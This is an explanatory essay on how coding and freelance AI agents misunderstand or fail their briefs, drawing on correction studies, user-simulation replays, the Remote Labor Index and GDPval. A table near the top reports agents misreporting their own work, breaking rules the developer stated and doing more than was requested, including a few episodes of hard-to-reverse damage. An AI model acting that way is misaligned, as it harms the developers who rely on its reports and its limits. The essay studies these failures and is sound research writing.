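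Some people interrupted the agent at a useful moment, when it had finished its plan and was about to start work. The tool call that marks this step made up 0.1% of all the agent's calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Evidently, some people read at least enough of the plan to object to it.

Developers sometimes correct an agent that understood them. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied why developers make corrections, using 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat. An AI model searched each session for episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. A second pass discarded almost half of the episodes for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. The table shows the most common problems separately for agents built into a code editor and agents that developers run by typing commands.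 One episode can have several problems.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule the developer had stated | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the state of the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
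| Did more than the developer requested | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |

In 44.1% of the episodes of misread intent, the instruction had left out something important. For example, a developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, but the agent built a single page that kept loading more content as the user scrolled. Such cases make up about 12% of all episodes (0.270 × 0.441). The estimate is rough, because the AI model matched the researchers' agreed label for the cause only 72% of the time, and the two researchers had agreed on 65% of causes.

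The largest category is more surprising. In these cases the agent broke a rule the developer had already stated, so a better brief would not obviously have helped. This does not conflict with *AM-Bench*, where agents nearly always kept stated rules. The *AM-Bench* result is a share of all runs, while this one is a share of complaints, and people are especially likely to complain when an agent ignores something they have told it. Real sessions can also go on for dozens of messages, which gives an agent more time to lose track of a rule than a five-minute test does.

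Misread intent was fairly rare per message. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 episodes of all kinds per user message in code editors and 0.051 on the command line. Multiplying these rates by the shares for misread intent in the table gives about one such episode for every 27 messages in an editor and one for every 80 on the command line. This is much lower than the 46% pushback rate in SWE-chat, partly because only some corrections concern intent, and partly because Tang and colleagues required firm evidence and counted repeated complaints about one problem as a single episode.

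Of the problems that were visibly resolved, the agent corrected only 3% on its own and 91% after the developer objected. These figures are weak evidence of how often agents catch their own mistakes, because the study counted an episode only if the developer had objected. It would usually miss an error that the agent noticed and fixed quietly.

About 90% of the episodes took up the developer's time or reduced their trust without damaging the software or anything connected to it, and only 11 of the 16,118 did damage that was hard to reverse. This supports the view that a wrong guess in programming is usually easy to undo, at least while somebody is watching. The rate of episodes per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Misread intent became a smaller share of episodes overall, but its share did not shrink within editors or within the command line, so the overall change probably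 reflects the growing number of command-line sessions.

### Corrections that people expect to make

Some corrections are part of briefing. *Programming by Chat* (2026), which covers 11,579 sessions in code editors, describes long sessions of repeated refinement and debugging. Tang and colleagues report that it found developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and refine their requests as they see results. A developer who types "add a calendar widget", sees the result and then asks for month names may have planned to work that way all along. Clark and Brennan describe people saving effort in the same way in conversation. In the log, this developer is hard to tell apart from one who is annoyed at having to explain what they meant.

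Other people start with a substantial instruction and then type little more than "continue". They may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention.

Logs also miss the most dissatisfied users. SWE-chat receives a session only when the developer saves the resulting code to the project, so it can miss sessions in which the developer gave up and discarded everything. An AI model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would fall to 58.6 if 20% of all sessions were missing and deserved a score of zero. Logs also contain no complaint when a developer fixes the agent's mistake by hand without mentioning it. Tang and colleagues think this hides small coding errors more than broken rules, because people tend to complain about broken rules.

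### Replaying a session with a different agent

To learn whether a question would have helped, researchers would need to rerun the session with an agent that asked it. The developer's original messages are of little use in a rerun because they respond to what the first agent did. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) instead uses a simulated user that works from the reasons behind those messages. An AI model reads a recorded session and lists what the developer wanted, what would satisfy each wish, and what led the developer to raise it. For example, if the developer objected because the agent saved a change too early, the simulated user objects only if the new agent also saves it too early.

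This is closer to a real client than the simulated users that have every wish ready from the start. Some wishes stay inactive until the agent finishes a feature or a test fails. Replays are scored on both results and effort:

adjusted success = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) ÷ (simulated user's messages + 1)

The opening request does not count as a message. Suppose the new agent meets 80% of the goals and the real developer sent three further messages. If the simulated user also sends three, the score is 80%. If it has to send seven, the score is 0.8 × 4 ÷ 8 = 40%.

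Kim and colleagues replayed 89 sessions with two agents. They told one to repeat the actions the developer had objected to and the other to avoid them. With one kind of simulated user, the second agent scored higher in 52 sessions and lower in 23. With the three other kinds they tried, the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment tests the simulator more than the agents, because the researchers told the second agent in advance what to avoid.

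Researchers could use the same method to compare an agent that asks with one that guesses, but only for wishes that the developer revealed in the original session. The simulated users are also still unreliable. In about half of the replays, they requested work that the real developer never asked for.

### Briefs from freelance projects

Coding logs contain little of designers' work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product design, architecture, animation and audio work. Each has a brief, input files and the freelancer's finished work, which took a median of 11.5 hours. The agent receives the brief and the files and works alone.

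One brief is for a new 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. Another is for a tree-care company's animated advertisement, which should last about a minute and match a recorded voiceover.

Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but work could pass every item and still fall below professional standards.

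The reasonable client is imaginary, though, so an evaluator who had only the loudspeaker brief might well have accepted styles that the real client rejected. The freelancer's finished work gives some idea of what the real client wanted, but it is only one of the designs that client might have liked.

When the benchmark appeared, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By October 2026, the leaderboard of Scale Labs, which helped develop the benchmark, listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 21.25% (51 projects) and GPT-6 Astra second with 20.83% (50 projects).

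Some of the rise may come from changes in how the agents were run, rather than from better models. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives an original spending limit of $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which had a limit of $150, while most other models had a limit of $50. The Center also added a second agent that checks the work against the brief and sends it back for revision. It says this improved the results but does not say by how much.

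### Failures of understanding and failures of skill

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems in the work of the first agents they tested, some of which had more than one.

| Problem | Share of deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of simple shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | An empty or unusable file |
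| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that changes from one view to the next |

None of these categories is about misunderstanding the brief, and most of the examples look like failures of skill. When an agent delivers eight seconds of video for a brief that calls for eight minutes, the brief has already stated the length. Other cases are less clear. A floor plan that does not match the client's sketch could come from misreading the sketch or from drawing badly. Fable 5's ring looked unprofessional partly because of the rounded prongs that hold the stone. A jeweller might have known to make them differently without being told. The agent may have lacked the skill to model better prongs, or it may not have realised that the client would care.

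The benchmark was also unlikely to reveal many misunderstandings. The freelancers supplied the briefs after finishing the work, and the researchers asked them for clarifications and missing materials. The researchers also excluded projects that required interaction with the client. The low scores therefore show that agents often fail even with a fairly complete brief, but they don't show how agents would do with the brief a client first sends.

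GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. It had apparently interpreted the client's request correctly. Only someone who opened the 3D model would notice the problem, and the Center found that an AI judge often missed such problems. The judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators put it at 6.25%. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order. This is somewhat reassuring for the many experiments on instructions that use AI judges, because their conclusions depend mostly on comparisons between conditions and less on absolute scores.

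### Professional tasks with more or less context

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, provides more direct evidence about what goes into a brief. Its tasks are based on the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations, and models did better when they received more context. This agrees with the experiments that delete information from instructions. But the overall improvement does not show how much of the benefit came from facts that only the client knows and how much came from explanations of how to do the job, which a skilled worker would not need.

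In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) describe the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index as well defined and relatively self-contained. They argue that high scores would not mean agents could take over whole professions.

Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, has since tested models on its own regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, where the model has to gather some of the context itself. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

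Epoch has an advantage over the Remote Labor Index because it is the client for this work and does not have to imagine one. A score of 65% still does not show whether a model failed to find the context or found it and did the work badly. Epoch could find out by giving the same model the same task again with all the context already collected.
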